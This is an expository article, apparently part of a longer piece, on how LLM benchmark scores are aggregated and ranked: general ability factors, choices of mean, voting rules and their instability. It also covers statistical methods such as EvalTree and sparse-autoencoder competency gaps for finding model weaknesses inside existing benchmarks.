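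Whether one general ability explains most benchmark results matters most to someone choosing a model for work that no benchmark covers. If it does, a high broad score is good evidence that the model will handle that work. If scores instead rise together because developers have paid to improve many kinds of work, a high score is good evidence only for those kinds, and progress will stay broad only as long as developers keep paying.

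### How large a weakness can remain

Even a general factor that explains 90% of the variance leaves room for serious weaknesses. Suppose scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation, a measure of their typical distance from the mean, of 15 points. The typical gap between a model's real score and the one its general ability predicts is then

$$15 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.90} \approx 4.7 \text{ points}$$

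The gaps between actual and predicted scores are larger than the 90% suggests because variance is measured in squared points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about one score in 20 differs from its prediction by more than nine points. If the gaps are also independent, a model tested on nine benchmarks has more than a one-in-three chance of at least one gap that large. Luck with the questions explains only a little of this, since a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 1.8 points on a 500-question benchmark.

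The typical gap is wider in Ilić and Gignac's data, at nearly 12 points. That estimate follows from an average standard deviation of about 20 points and a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance.

Using three factors instead of a single average improves predictions of benchmark scores only slightly. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. For the four benchmarks of paid work, the plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. On a benchmark with a standard deviation of 15 points, that would reduce the typical error from 7.1 points to 6.5. The improvement was larger than chance would explain, and it also appeared on seven of the eight other benchmarks. But with methods based on decision trees, which predicted the work benchmarks less well overall, three factors did worse than the average. Most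 of the variance that the average leaves unexplained therefore seems to be specific to individual benchmarks, so a list of three abilities would not explain it either.

Weaknesses that all models share are even harder to find this way, because factor analysis uses only the differences between models. If every model lost 40 points on a benchmark, the average would fall by 40 and every correlation would stay the same. Finding such a weakness takes an outside standard, such as human performance. In the tests adapted by Haznitrama and colleagues, models generally did worse with pictures than with text. People showed no such general difficulty, and on the pattern puzzles they averaged 81% with pictures and about 44% with text, though different people took the two versions.

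Other weaknesses are hidden before the analysis begins, because the table contains only one number for each benchmark. The invented model that did badly on a small share of the questions lost only 2.75 points overall, well within the ordinary gap of 4.7 points, so nobody looking at the table would have reason to investigate.

### Evidence from individual answers

Researchers can find some of the weaknesses that broad scores hide by analysing answers to individual questions. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analysed about 14 million answers to MMLU from 1,000 open-weight models. It compared a statistical model that gave each language model a single ability with one that gave it two, one for STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and one for all other subjects. The two abilities were almost perfectly correlated (0.965), but the two-ability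 model was still better at predicting answers that weren't used to fit it.

That small difference can affect which model someone buys. Paquin and Jain found that someone who picks the top 50 models for STEM work by overall MMLU score would miss about 11 of the 50 best at STEM. STEM questions make up less than a quarter of the exam, so the overall score mostly reflects other subjects. Many models near the top have similar scores, so even a slight difference between overall and STEM ability can change which ones make the list.

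Paquin and Jain also argue that MMLU mainly tests recall of facts, but their evidence is weaker. It relies partly on features of the questions' wording that explain less than 4% of the variation in difficulty. They acknowledge that their division of subjects is also rough, since college biology counts as STEM but needs a lot of recall, and formal logic does not count as STEM.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison, using six benchmarks and more than 4,000 models. They tested how well several possible structures predicted whether individual answers would be right, including one general ability, six separate abilities, and a general ability with a further ability for each benchmark. They measured how often each structure gave a higher chance of success to a right answer than to a wrong one. Guessing would achieve 50%. One general ability achieved 90%,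 and adding benchmark-specific abilities raised this to 95%.

Six separate abilities also reached 95%, but they explained less well why scores on different benchmarks correlate. Hardy and colleagues therefore conclude that the general factor is real but not enough on its own. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) similarly combines a separate ability in each domain with a general trait across them.

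The benchmark-specific abilities partly support the contingent world. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to do better on the ability specific to an instruction-following test and worse on the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. But a benchmark's name doesn't reliably show what its questions have in common. When Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the questions among the six benchmarks, some of the more flexible structures still fitted well. ADeLe's developers, whose method rates questions by the abilities they demand, reject factor analysis as a way to identify abilities.

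Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by the general factor alone. The overall order changed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% of the original leaderboard, only one stayed in the top 1%. The top places were unusually crowded because many entries were slight variations on a few base models, so rankings of the leading companies' models may be more stable.

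## How far rankings depend on the averaging rule and the choice of tasks

GLUE, SuperGLUE, XTREME and BIG-bench all rank models by the arithmetic mean of their task scores. Other kinds of average can put the same scores in a different order. Suppose model A scores 95, 95 and 50 on three tasks, and model B scores 79 on each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| Geometric mean | 76.7 | 79.0 |
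| Harmonic mean | 73.1 | 79.0 |

The geometric mean of $J$ scores is the $J$th root of their product. The harmonic mean is $J$ divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals.

Choosing a mean involves judging how much weak results should count. With the arithmetic mean, a point counts the same on every task, so the 32 points that A gains on two tasks outweigh the 29 it loses on the third. With the geometric mean, equal percentage changes count the same, so a rise from 50 to 55 counts as much as one from 90 to 99. An extra point on A's weak task then counts 1.9 times as much as one on a strong task, and with the harmonic mean it counts 3.6 times as much.

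The more uneven a model's scores, the further its geometric mean falls below its arithmetic mean. If the scores are not too scattered,

$$\text{geometric mean} \approx \text{arithmetic mean} - \frac{\text{variance}}{2 \times \text{arithmetic mean}}$$

If two models both average about 80 across tasks, with standard deviations of 5 and 15 points, their geometric means are about 0.2 and 1.4 points below their arithmetic means, respectively. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean can therefore reverse a lead of about one point, but not a five-point lead unless the leader's scores are extremely uneven.

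### Lessons from comparing computers

Computer engineers argued about averages long before language researchers did. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes tests that buyers use to compare processors. Church and Alonso (2024), in *Emerging trends*, recount SPEC's history from a talk by John Mashey, who helped create it. Before SPEC, manufacturers relied on small test programs such as Dhrystone, and marketing staff asked engineers to add an instruction to the chip just to do well on it. SPEC instead used real programs, including a compiler and a spreadsheet, and reported how many times faster a machine ran each one than a 1978 reference computer.

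The arithmetic mean of ratios like these can give contradictory results when the reference changes. Suppose machine X runs one program twice as fast as machine Y and another half as fast. If Y is the reference, X's speeds are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. If X is the reference, Y also averages 1.25, so each machine looks 25% faster than the other. The geometric mean is 1 either way. Fleming and Wallace recommended it for this kind of result in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986).

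SPEC gives another reason for using the geometric mean, with the example of a system that scores 1 on one test and 100 on another. A 10% improvement on the first test raises the arithmetic mean by only 0.1%, while a 10% improvement on the second raises it by about 10%. The geometric mean rises by the same percentage in both cases.

Not everyone accepted this advice. Mashey (2005), in *Summarizing performance is no mean feat*, describes a decades-long "war of means". Iqbal and John (2010), in *Confusion by All Means*, note that many researchers criticised SPEC's choice. Mashey defended that choice by treating the programs in a suite as a sample from a larger population, so that the right average depends on how results are distributed in that population.

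The case for the geometric mean is weaker for accuracy than for speed. Speed is the reciprocal of running time, so the geometric mean ranks machines the same way whichever of the two an engineer measures. Accuracy and error rate add up to 100% and are not reciprocals, so the geometric mean can rank models differently depending on which is used. Model A's error rates are 5, 5 and 50, with a geometric mean of 10.8, while B's is 21. A therefore ranks ahead of B on error rate but behind it on accuracy. The geometric mean also drops to zero if a model scores zero on a single task, however well it does on the rest.

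### Did people still lead GLUE and SuperGLUE?

In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) re-ranked four leaderboards from May 2021 using the geometric and harmonic means. The human baseline was 16th on GLUE and third on SuperGLUE by the official averages, but first on both in the new rankings. They concluded that models had not yet reached the human level on SuperGLUE. The order did not change on XTREME or on XGLUE, another multilingual suite.

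The human baseline rose because the new averages covered different tasks. For SuperGLUE, they included the two diagnostic sets that the official score leaves out. People did much better than models on these sets, and including them puts people ahead of Microsoft's DeBERTa on the arithmetic mean too, by 89.4 to 88.3. Without them, DeBERTa leads even on the geometric mean, by 89.9 to 89.1.

Something similar happened with GLUE, where the published averages can be reproduced only if each model's mean includes an extra low score, about 53 for DeBERTa, that the human mean lacks. That score probably comes from GLUE's diagnostic set. On the ten scores that both have, the geometric mean is about 90.5 for DeBERTa and 86.9 for humans. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (*Vote'n'Rank*, 2022) also found that on both GLUE and SuperGLUE, the geometric mean gave the same top seven as the arithmetic mean.

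Mashey questioned the models' lead on SuperGLUE for a different reason. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 averaged 90.6 against 89.8 for people, but Church and Alonso report that this lead depended on an outlier in MultiRC, the task of marking candidate answers true or false. Without MultiRC, people average 93.1 and ERNIE 92.7, but if only MultiRC's exact-match score is removed, ERNIE still leads by 92.2 to 91.7.

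A model's overall lead can depend on a single task. If a model leads by an average of $L$ points across $J$ equally weighted tasks, dropping a task reverses the order when the model's advantage on that task is more than $J \times L$ points. ERNIE led by an average of 0.83 points across eight tasks, so the threshold was just under seven points. Its advantage on MultiRC was about nine, so dropping that task would have put ERNIE behind.

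Mashey also pointed out that people beat the model on four of the eight tasks and lost on the other four. With such an even split, the better choice depends on which tasks matter to the user. Church and Alonso propose dividing every score by the human score and taking the geometric mean of the ratios. This would deal with the mixed units in SuperGLUE, which averages accuracy with F1, but the choice would still depend on the user's priorities. It would also make every result depend on uncertain human baselines.

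### The Benchmark Lottery

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of tasks affects rankings. They took the SuperGLUE task scores of 55 models and recalculated the average for every possible selection of tasks. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, and six models came first in at least one of them. These selections also produced almost 60 different top-three rankings.

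This probably overstates the problem for a typical leaderboard, because many of the 55 models were variants of one basic design from a single study, and models with similar scores swap places easily.

Dehghani and colleagues found the same effect in other fields, though. On the Long Range Arena, which tests how well models handle long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks. They also compared 32 models on VTAB, a suite of 19 image tasks in three categories, and each category had a different winner. Rankings on single tasks had an average correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, and a few were negatively correlated with it.

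Dehghani and colleagues also object that averages favour all-round models over specialised ones, although a user may need only one skill. The geometric mean would make this worse, because it penalises uneven scores more heavily. GLUE, however, was meant to reward all-round models.

### Counting wins instead of points

Some researchers treat each task as a voter that ranks the models, and combine the rankings instead of the scores. This prevents a task with widely spread scores from dominating the total.

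Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, look for the overall order that disagrees least with the task rankings, known as the Kemeny consensus. They measure disagreement by counting the pairs of systems that the overall order and each task ranking put in opposite orders. Finding the consensus exactly is impractical for long lists of systems, so they approximate it with the Borda count, which gives a system one point on each task for every system it beats.

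The Borda count produced the same winner as the arithmetic mean on GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME. The full rankings were similar, with correlations from 0.82 to 0.92, but the system ranked third on XTREME by the mean was sixth by the Borda count. When Colombo and colleagues removed tasks at random, the Borda ranking changed less than the ranking by means.

Ranks ignore the size of a weakness. In the example at the start, A beats B on two of three tasks, so it wins on the Borda count. It would still win if its third score fell from 50 to zero. The Borda count can therefore hide a serious failure more completely than the arithmetic mean, which would fall with that score.

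Rofin and colleagues compared eight voting rules. On GLUE, the human baseline came 15th by the arithmetic mean but second under a rule that counts only first places, because people's results were uneven but the best on several tasks. On SuperGLUE, people came first outright under three of the rules and tied with ERNIE under a fourth.

Stanford's HELM ranks models by their mean win rate. If there are $m$ models and $n$ tasks, model $i$'s win rate is

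$$w_i = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\text{number of tasks on which } i \text{ beats } j}{n}$$

This method gives the same order as the Borda count if there are no ties. Surprisingly, adding a new model can change the order of two existing ones. Suppose model X beats model Y on three of five tasks, and then model Z joins. If the order is X, Y, Z on the three tasks that X wins and Y, Z, X on the other two, Y moves ahead of X overall.

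| | Win rate before Z | Win rate after Z |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 60% |
| Model Y | 40% | 70% |
| Model Z | – | 20% |

Adding Z moves Y ahead of X, although neither model's scores have changed. Z loses to Y on all five tasks but to X on only three, so Y gains more wins than X.

This also happens with real results. Rofin and colleagues started with two randomly chosen systems and added the others one at a time. The order of the first two changed about eight times on GLUE, which had 30 systems, and about five times on SuperGLUE, which had 22. It never changed under the arithmetic mean, because a system's average doesn't depend on which others are included.

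In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU's high-school world history questions by averaging each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and output length. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved GPT-3.5 up to fourth and Claude 3 Opus down to fifth. They found reversals of this kind in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects. However, these measures conflict, since fast models are often less accurate. Rankings based on several versions of accuracy agreed almost perfectly.

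Mean win rate has an advantage too, because it is harder to manipulate than the arithmetic mean. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put the model in first place, assuming that training on a task makes the model the best at it. The median model among 4,507 on BIG-Bench Hard would need 22 of the 24 tasks under mean win rate and 13 under the arithmetic mean.

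The difference arises because a single task can add only a limited amount to a win rate. A middling model already beats about half of the others, so coming first on one more task out of 24 raises its win rate by about two percentage points. If the leader's win rate is 95%, the middling model would have to come first on 22 tasks to catch up. With the arithmetic mean, a jump from 30% to 100% on one task counts in full, even if a much smaller gain would have put the model first on that task.

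### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

The problem with mean win rate has no perfect solution. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, translate the conditions into benchmark terms:

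1. No single task decides the whole ranking.
2. If every task puts X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
3. The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks order those two.
4. The rule works for any combination of task rankings.

Mean win rate fails the third condition, as the example with model Z shows. Arrow's theorem does not apply to arithmetic means, since they use the scores themselves. But taking a mean requires assuming that a point on one task is comparable with a point on another.

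The theorem also doesn't say how often a real suite will run into trouble. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured two properties. The first, diversity, is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models:

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{12\,S}{n^2(m^3 - m)}$$

$S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total over all $n$ tasks and the average of these totals. Diversity is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and close to 1 if the rankings are random. In the example with X, Y and Z, diversity is 0.72.

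The second property, sensitivity, is how much the overall ranking can change when the order of the models on each task stays the same. For benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt kept the top fifth of the models and searched for the other models that would change the order of that group most if added. For benchmarks that use means, they replaced some of the correct answers with random ones, in different proportions for each task, and searched for the combination of proportions that changed the ranking most.

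More diverse suites were also more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96 across the suites that use means and 0.61 across those that use win rates.

| Suite | Diversity | Pairs that could change order | Largest possible move, as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

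These are worst cases, and some of the changes are less trivial than they sound. If half of a task's answers become random, a ten-point gap between two models shrinks to about five. The models keep their order on that task, but the task counts half as much in the average. The search is therefore for the most disruptive set of task weights, and it could reduce one task's weight to about a hundredth of another's. But even when every task kept at least half of its original answers, 13% of the pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard could change order.

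The choice of models also affects the comparison. Zhang and Hardt used only the top 100 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and rankings vary more between tasks when models are close in ability. Of the eleven suites that use win rates, seven test image generators, so those seven are weaker evidence about language models.

The trade-off is almost unavoidable. If every task ranks the models in the same order, no set of weights can change that order, but one task would have been enough. To reveal different strengths, a suite has to include tasks that rank the models differently, and its overall ranking then depends on how much each task counts.

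### When one model leads under every rule

If one model beats another on every task, it stays ahead under all three means, as well as the Borda count and mean win rate, whatever weight each task has. This is common when the models were released years apart, because benchmark scores tend to rise together, but much less common among current rivals. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by about a point on the October version of the Artificial Analysis index, although it was 11 points behind in physics. Reducing the weight of every test proportionally to free up about 8% of the total, then giving that 8% to the physics test, would erase a lead of exactly one point.

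Even if everyone agrees on the rule, rankings depend partly on chance. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues repeatedly drew new random samples of MMLU's questions and ranked the models again on accuracy, speed and length. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples on average, and the full ranking stayed the same in 75.6%.

They suggest publishing a shortlist when no model beats every other in head-to-head comparisons. The shortlist is the smallest group in which each model beats every model outside it. The user then chooses from it according to what matters most for the job. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning problems. Forty datasets gave a consistent ranking, and another 21 had a model that beat all the others. Of the remaining 19, 18 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

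## Finding specific weaknesses inside existing benchmarks

A user choosing from a shortlist of models needs to know what each one does badly. Existing benchmark results may already show this. Burnell and colleagues want researchers to publish instance-level results, which give a model's result on each question. Anyone can use these to score each skill separately once the questions have been sorted by skill. Recent methods use a language model to sort them.

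### One layer of skills

In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe QualEval, an early method they rebuilt to compare with their own. A language model reads the benchmark in small batches, lists the capabilities each batch tests, and merges the lists until about 20 capabilities remain. The model then rates how much each question depends on each capability, and an optimisation program assigns every question to two capabilities to maximise the total rating. This gives an accuracy figure for each capability instead of one for the whole benchmark.

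Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) developed a finer-grained method, Skill-Slices, in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*. They used about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks, most of which include images. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each question and name the skill behind each step, at several levels from broad ("visual recognition") to narrow ("treble clef recognition"). Pooling questions that shared a skill gave 278 slices of at least 100 questions each.

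GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored within 0.4% of one another overall on these questions. But Gemini was 18% more accurate than the average of the other two at computing molar mass, and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law.

Labels written by a language model can be wrong. Moayeri and colleagues asked people to check 640 of them, and these reviewers judged 95.7% relevant to the question. Checks by other language models gave a similar figure, which hardly changed for questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. This is reassuring because the hardest questions are often the most useful for finding weaknesses.

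They also used the differences between slices to choose a model for each question, sending it to whichever of the three had done best on the relevant skills in the other questions. This raised accuracy by up to 3.2% compared with using one model for everything. The gain is small, but it would be hard to explain if the differences were only noise.

### How EvalTree builds its tree

A single layer of groups forces a choice between broad groups, which can hide a weakness, and narrow ones, which contain few questions. EvalTree arranges a benchmark's questions in a tree, so that a user can look at both. It does this in four stages:

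1. A language model reads each question with its correct solution and writes a phrase describing the skill involved, leaving out the details of the question.
2. An embedding model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A program divides the phrases into clusters with K-means, which assigns each phrase to the nearest of several centres. It tries two to ten clusters and keeps the division with the best silhouette score, a measure of how much closer the phrases are to their own cluster than to the next nearest. It then divides each cluster in the same way, stopping where no division gets a positive score.
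4. Working up from the individual questions, a language model describes each cluster with a phrase that covers everything below it.

Each node in the tree is a capability together with the questions that test it. EvalTree adds the tested model's results only after building the tree, so the clusters can't form around that model's accidental failures.

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the method with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. The model got 75.1% of the questions on counting combinations and arrangements right, but 49.1% of those on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. These figures are too old to describe current models.

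### From a low score to a reported weakness

A low score at one node could be bad luck, so EvalTree applies a binomial test. The user chooses a threshold $\tau$, such as 50% accuracy. If the model got $k$ of a node's $n$ questions right, the test calculates how likely a model with a true accuracy of exactly $\tau$ would be to do that badly or worse:

$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\,\tau^{i}(1-\tau)^{n-i}$$

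The node counts as low if $p$ is below 0.05. With a threshold of 50%, small nodes need a much lower score to qualify:

| Questions in the node | Most right answers that still count as low | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 100 | 41 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 473 | 47.3% |

EvalTree then works down from the top of the tree. It reports a node as a weakness if the node has at least five questions and counts as low, and every direct child with 20 or more questions also counts as low. Otherwise, it moves on to the node's children. After reporting a node, it skips everything below it, so no question contributes to two weaknesses.

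The condition about children avoids labels that are too vague. Zeng and colleagues explain it with algebra, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model gets 84 of 200 algebra questions right, which is low enough to count as a weakness. It got 60 of 80 right on the four basic operations, but only 24 of 120 on abstract algebra. EvalTree would report abstract algebra instead of algebra as a whole, provided that scores on the larger groups within abstract algebra were also low enough.

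The same condition can make a reported weakness too narrow. If a model answers 9 of the 25 questions in a child node correctly, its accuracy there is 36%. The node still doesn't count as low, because a model with a true accuracy of 50% would do that badly about 11% of the time. EvalTree therefore can't report the parent node, even if the model's accuracy on the parent is also 36% over hundreds of questions.

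### Comparisons with other methods

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with QualEval and TextDiff. In TextDiff, a language model reads 50 questions that the tested model got wrong and 50 it got right, then proposes 20 possible weaknesses.

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses to check these methods against, so the team simulated a model with ten known ones. In one version, the simulated model had a 70% chance of correctly answering a MATH question that involved none of these weaknesses. Each weakness a question involved multiplied that chance by 0.2, so one weakness reduced it to 14% and two to 2.8%. The table shows how well each method's list of ten weaknesses matched the real ones. Low precision means the list covers many questions that involve no real weakness, and low recall means it misses many that do.

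| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

QualEval had almost perfect recall because its categories were so broad. One planted weakness was using Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. EvalTree named the formulas, while QualEval reported trouble solving linear, polynomial and quadratic equations.

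The planted weaknesses in this version were far more severe than the gap found in GPT-4o mini. EvalTree also led for most list lengths in milder versions, including one in which each weakness only halved the chance of success. But GPT-4o mini both wrote EvalTree's labels and decided which questions involved each weakness, so the comparison would not reveal mistakes that GPT-4o mini makes consistently.

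The team looked for real models' weaknesses using one set of questions and checked them on another. The models had the lowest accuracy on new questions that tested the weaknesses EvalTree had identified. TextDiff sometimes reported a weakness that wasn't there. For example, it listed matrices and determinants as a weakness of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, but the model got 60% of the new questions on that subject right, compared with about 49% overall. To find 20 weaknesses on MATH, TextDiff cost about 20 times as much as EvalTree in language-model use, and QualEval cost about eight times as much.

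### Training on the weaknesses

A list of weaknesses is more useful if it helps a developer fix them. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 128 new practice questions, with answers, aimed at the nine weaknesses that EvalTree had found in Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. Training on these questions raised the model's accuracy from 48.7% to 52.4%, a gain of 3.7 points. Training on the same number of general mathematics questions raised it by only about 1.5 points.

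They repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a small programming model, on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science code. Training on questions aimed at five weaknesses raised its accuracy from 29.2% to 36.9%. On both benchmarks, the targeted questions worked slightly better than the same number of the benchmark's own questions, with others set aside for the final test.

The standard errors were about 0.3 points, but they measure variation between five training runs, not variation from the choice of test questions. The test sets had 1,000 questions for MATH and 400 for DS-1000, so the two-point advantage over general practice on MATH is less certain than the standard errors suggest. The results also depend on how EvalTree builds the tree. A different clustering method did about as well on MATH (52.9%) but reached only 33.4% on DS-1000.

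### A weakness that came from the voters

EvalTree can also expose problems with a benchmark. Zeng and colleagues built a tree from 44,230 user requests on the voting site Chatbot Arena and ranked 64 models at each node. At a node for inclusive and ethical communication in sensitive contexts, two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of the requests at this node as toxic, compared with 4.7% across the whole site. The stronger models tended to refuse such requests, and voters disliked the refusals. When one answer was toxic and the other was not, voters chose the toxic one 86.8% of the time at this node and 50.9% of the time across the site.

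The 86.8% may come from very few votes, since 33 out of 38 gives that figure. Even with only 38 votes, the plausible range would be about 73% to 94%, still a clear majority. So GPT-4's low rank at this node is poor evidence that it communicates badly on sensitive subjects. Someone who saw only the node's name and the ranking would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion, and finding the cause required reading the requests.

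### Using the model's own concepts

EvalTree groups questions by the skills that a language model identifies in them. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) describes the "competency gaps" method, first released in December 2025, which instead uses patterns inside the tested model.

A language model represents each piece of text it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that learns to rebuild these lists from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. Ideally each pattern corresponds to one concept, such as "historical dates". Another language model labels a pattern from the passages that activate it most strongly.

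The method scores a model on a concept with a weighted average, in which questions that activate the concept more strongly count for more. If $s_{c,i}$ is the average activation of concept $c$ on question $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

Suppose a concept has activations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three questions, and the model gets only the first one wrong. Its accuracy is 67%, but its score for the concept is 0.4. Adding up the activations on all questions, whether or not the model answered them correctly, shows how much of a benchmark involves each concept. A total close to zero means the benchmark hardly tests the concept.

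Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The main set of ten benchmarks covered factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias.

The findings about benchmarks are more convincing because anyone can check them by reading the questions. For example, the method suggested that MMLU had no questions on the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring, and a keyword search and manual review confirmed this. Compilation and computer security were among the least covered concepts in SWE-Bench, and none of the 12 software projects it draws on is a compiler or a security tool. In the main set, 314 concepts were missing from all ten benchmarks, including an assistant explaining why it needs more information.

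The findings about models are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B scored well on concepts related to coding and offering help, and badly on concepts related to time, palindromes and politely refusing requests. But none of the ten benchmarks tests refusals. The low refusal score means that the model gave wrong answers to questions that activated the refusal concept, which could happen even if it refuses requests well.

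The method also reports many gaps, more than 8,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. A concept counts as a gap if the model's score on it is practically zero, and the basic definition sets no minimum number of questions. If a rare concept has only three questions, a model that is right half the time will fail all of them one time in eight.

Bohacek and colleagues checked their results for Llama against those of AutoDetect, in which language models write and grade new test questions. Their method flagged 42 of the 43 categories that AutoDetect had found weak, but it also flagged all 73 of AutoDetect's other categories. The agreement is therefore little evidence of accuracy, because a method that flags nearly every category will find nearly every known weakness.

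A follow-up experiment on Qwen3-4B is a better kind of check, though a very small one. The model had a low score on a concept labelled "Foreign languages, names". It solved one logic problem eight times out of ten when the characters were unnamed, and three times out of ten when they were called Omar and Mahmoud. If the names made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time. The experiment had no version with familiar English names, so any names at all might have caused the drop.

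### The statistical cost of small slices

Every method that divides up a benchmark makes its results less precise. If a model's accuracy is $p$ on $n$ questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way on 5,000 questions and about 14 points on 50. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

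Checking many slices also produces false alarms. When no weakness exists, about five in every hundred independent tests at the 5% level will still flag one, and some of these false alarms look serious. For example, if a model's true accuracy is 50% on each of a hundred separate slices of 50 questions, the worst slice will typically score about 32%. The lowest scores in any long list of slices therefore tend to make weaknesses look worse than they are, and an analyst should measure those slices again on new questions.

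A stricter test avoids most false alarms but misses more real weaknesses. With a hundred slices, the simplest correction lowers the significance level from 5% to 0.05%. On a slice of 50 questions, a model's score then counts as significantly below 50% only if it gets 13 or fewer right, instead of 18 or fewer. If the model's true accuracy on that slice is 35%, the chance of detecting the weakness falls from about 62% to 12%.

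EvalTree doesn't correct for multiple tests. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave users to account for it when choosing the threshold. That can work if the threshold is well below the model's usual accuracy. In the training experiment it was 40%, so a slice of 50 questions counted as low if the model got 13 or fewer right. A model with a true accuracy of 49% on the slice, close to Llama's overall result, would score that low less than one time in a thousand. But a low threshold will miss most slices where the model's accuracy is only slightly below its average, and it doesn't guarantee any particular rate of false alarms.

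Chance can also make one model look better than another. Suppose two models are equally good at everything, and on 30% of questions exactly one of them is right. Across 300 separate slices of 100 questions each, chance alone would give the first model a lead of about 16 points on its best slice. Gemini's lead on molar mass is not much bigger, although it is measured against the average of two models, which reduces the noise somewhat. The accuracy gained by sending questions to different models is stronger evidence of real differences than any single gap.

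### Weaknesses that regrouping can't find

MMLU has no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis, so regrouping its questions can't show how well a model understands that subject. The competency-gaps method can detect the omission, but someone has to write new questions to test the model. The method also can't detect missing subjects for which the tested model has no internal concept, and these may be the ones the model knows least about.

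Existing questions also can't reliably separate two skills that nearly always appear together. If most questions about musical notes also require reading a picture, a low score could reflect a weakness in either skill. Moayeri and colleagues therefore wrote short new questions about single steps, such as which notes a picture shows, and asked each one five times. If the answers contradicted one another, at least one had to be wrong. Models gave contradictory answers more often on skills where their slice accuracy was low, with a correlation of −0.675. This supports the slice results, but the method can't detect a wrong answer that a model repeats every time.

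A slice can also have a low score because its questions are hard. Bohacek and colleagues ran EvalTree on MATH for their five models. At the strictest setting, the first weakness reported for Llama 3.1 8B and the first for Qwen3-4B were identically worded, and concerned advanced work with functions, sequences and series. Both models may be unusually bad at this, or the questions may be hard for most models. Comparing several models on the same slice, as Skill-Slices does, helps to identify a weakness particular to one of them, but doesn't show what makes the questions hard. ADeLe is meant to capture that by rating how much of each ability a question demands.

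## Rating test questions by the abilities they demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method for telling whether a model lacks a skill or was given a hard set of questions. The method rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities, without using any model's answers, and then describes each model by the level of demand it can handle. *Nature* published the method in April 2026.

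ADeLe addresses both complaints about benchmarks. Its profile of 18 abilities gives more detail than an average. Its scales have no maximum, so they don't saturate, according to Zhou and colleagues.

### How a question gets its ratings

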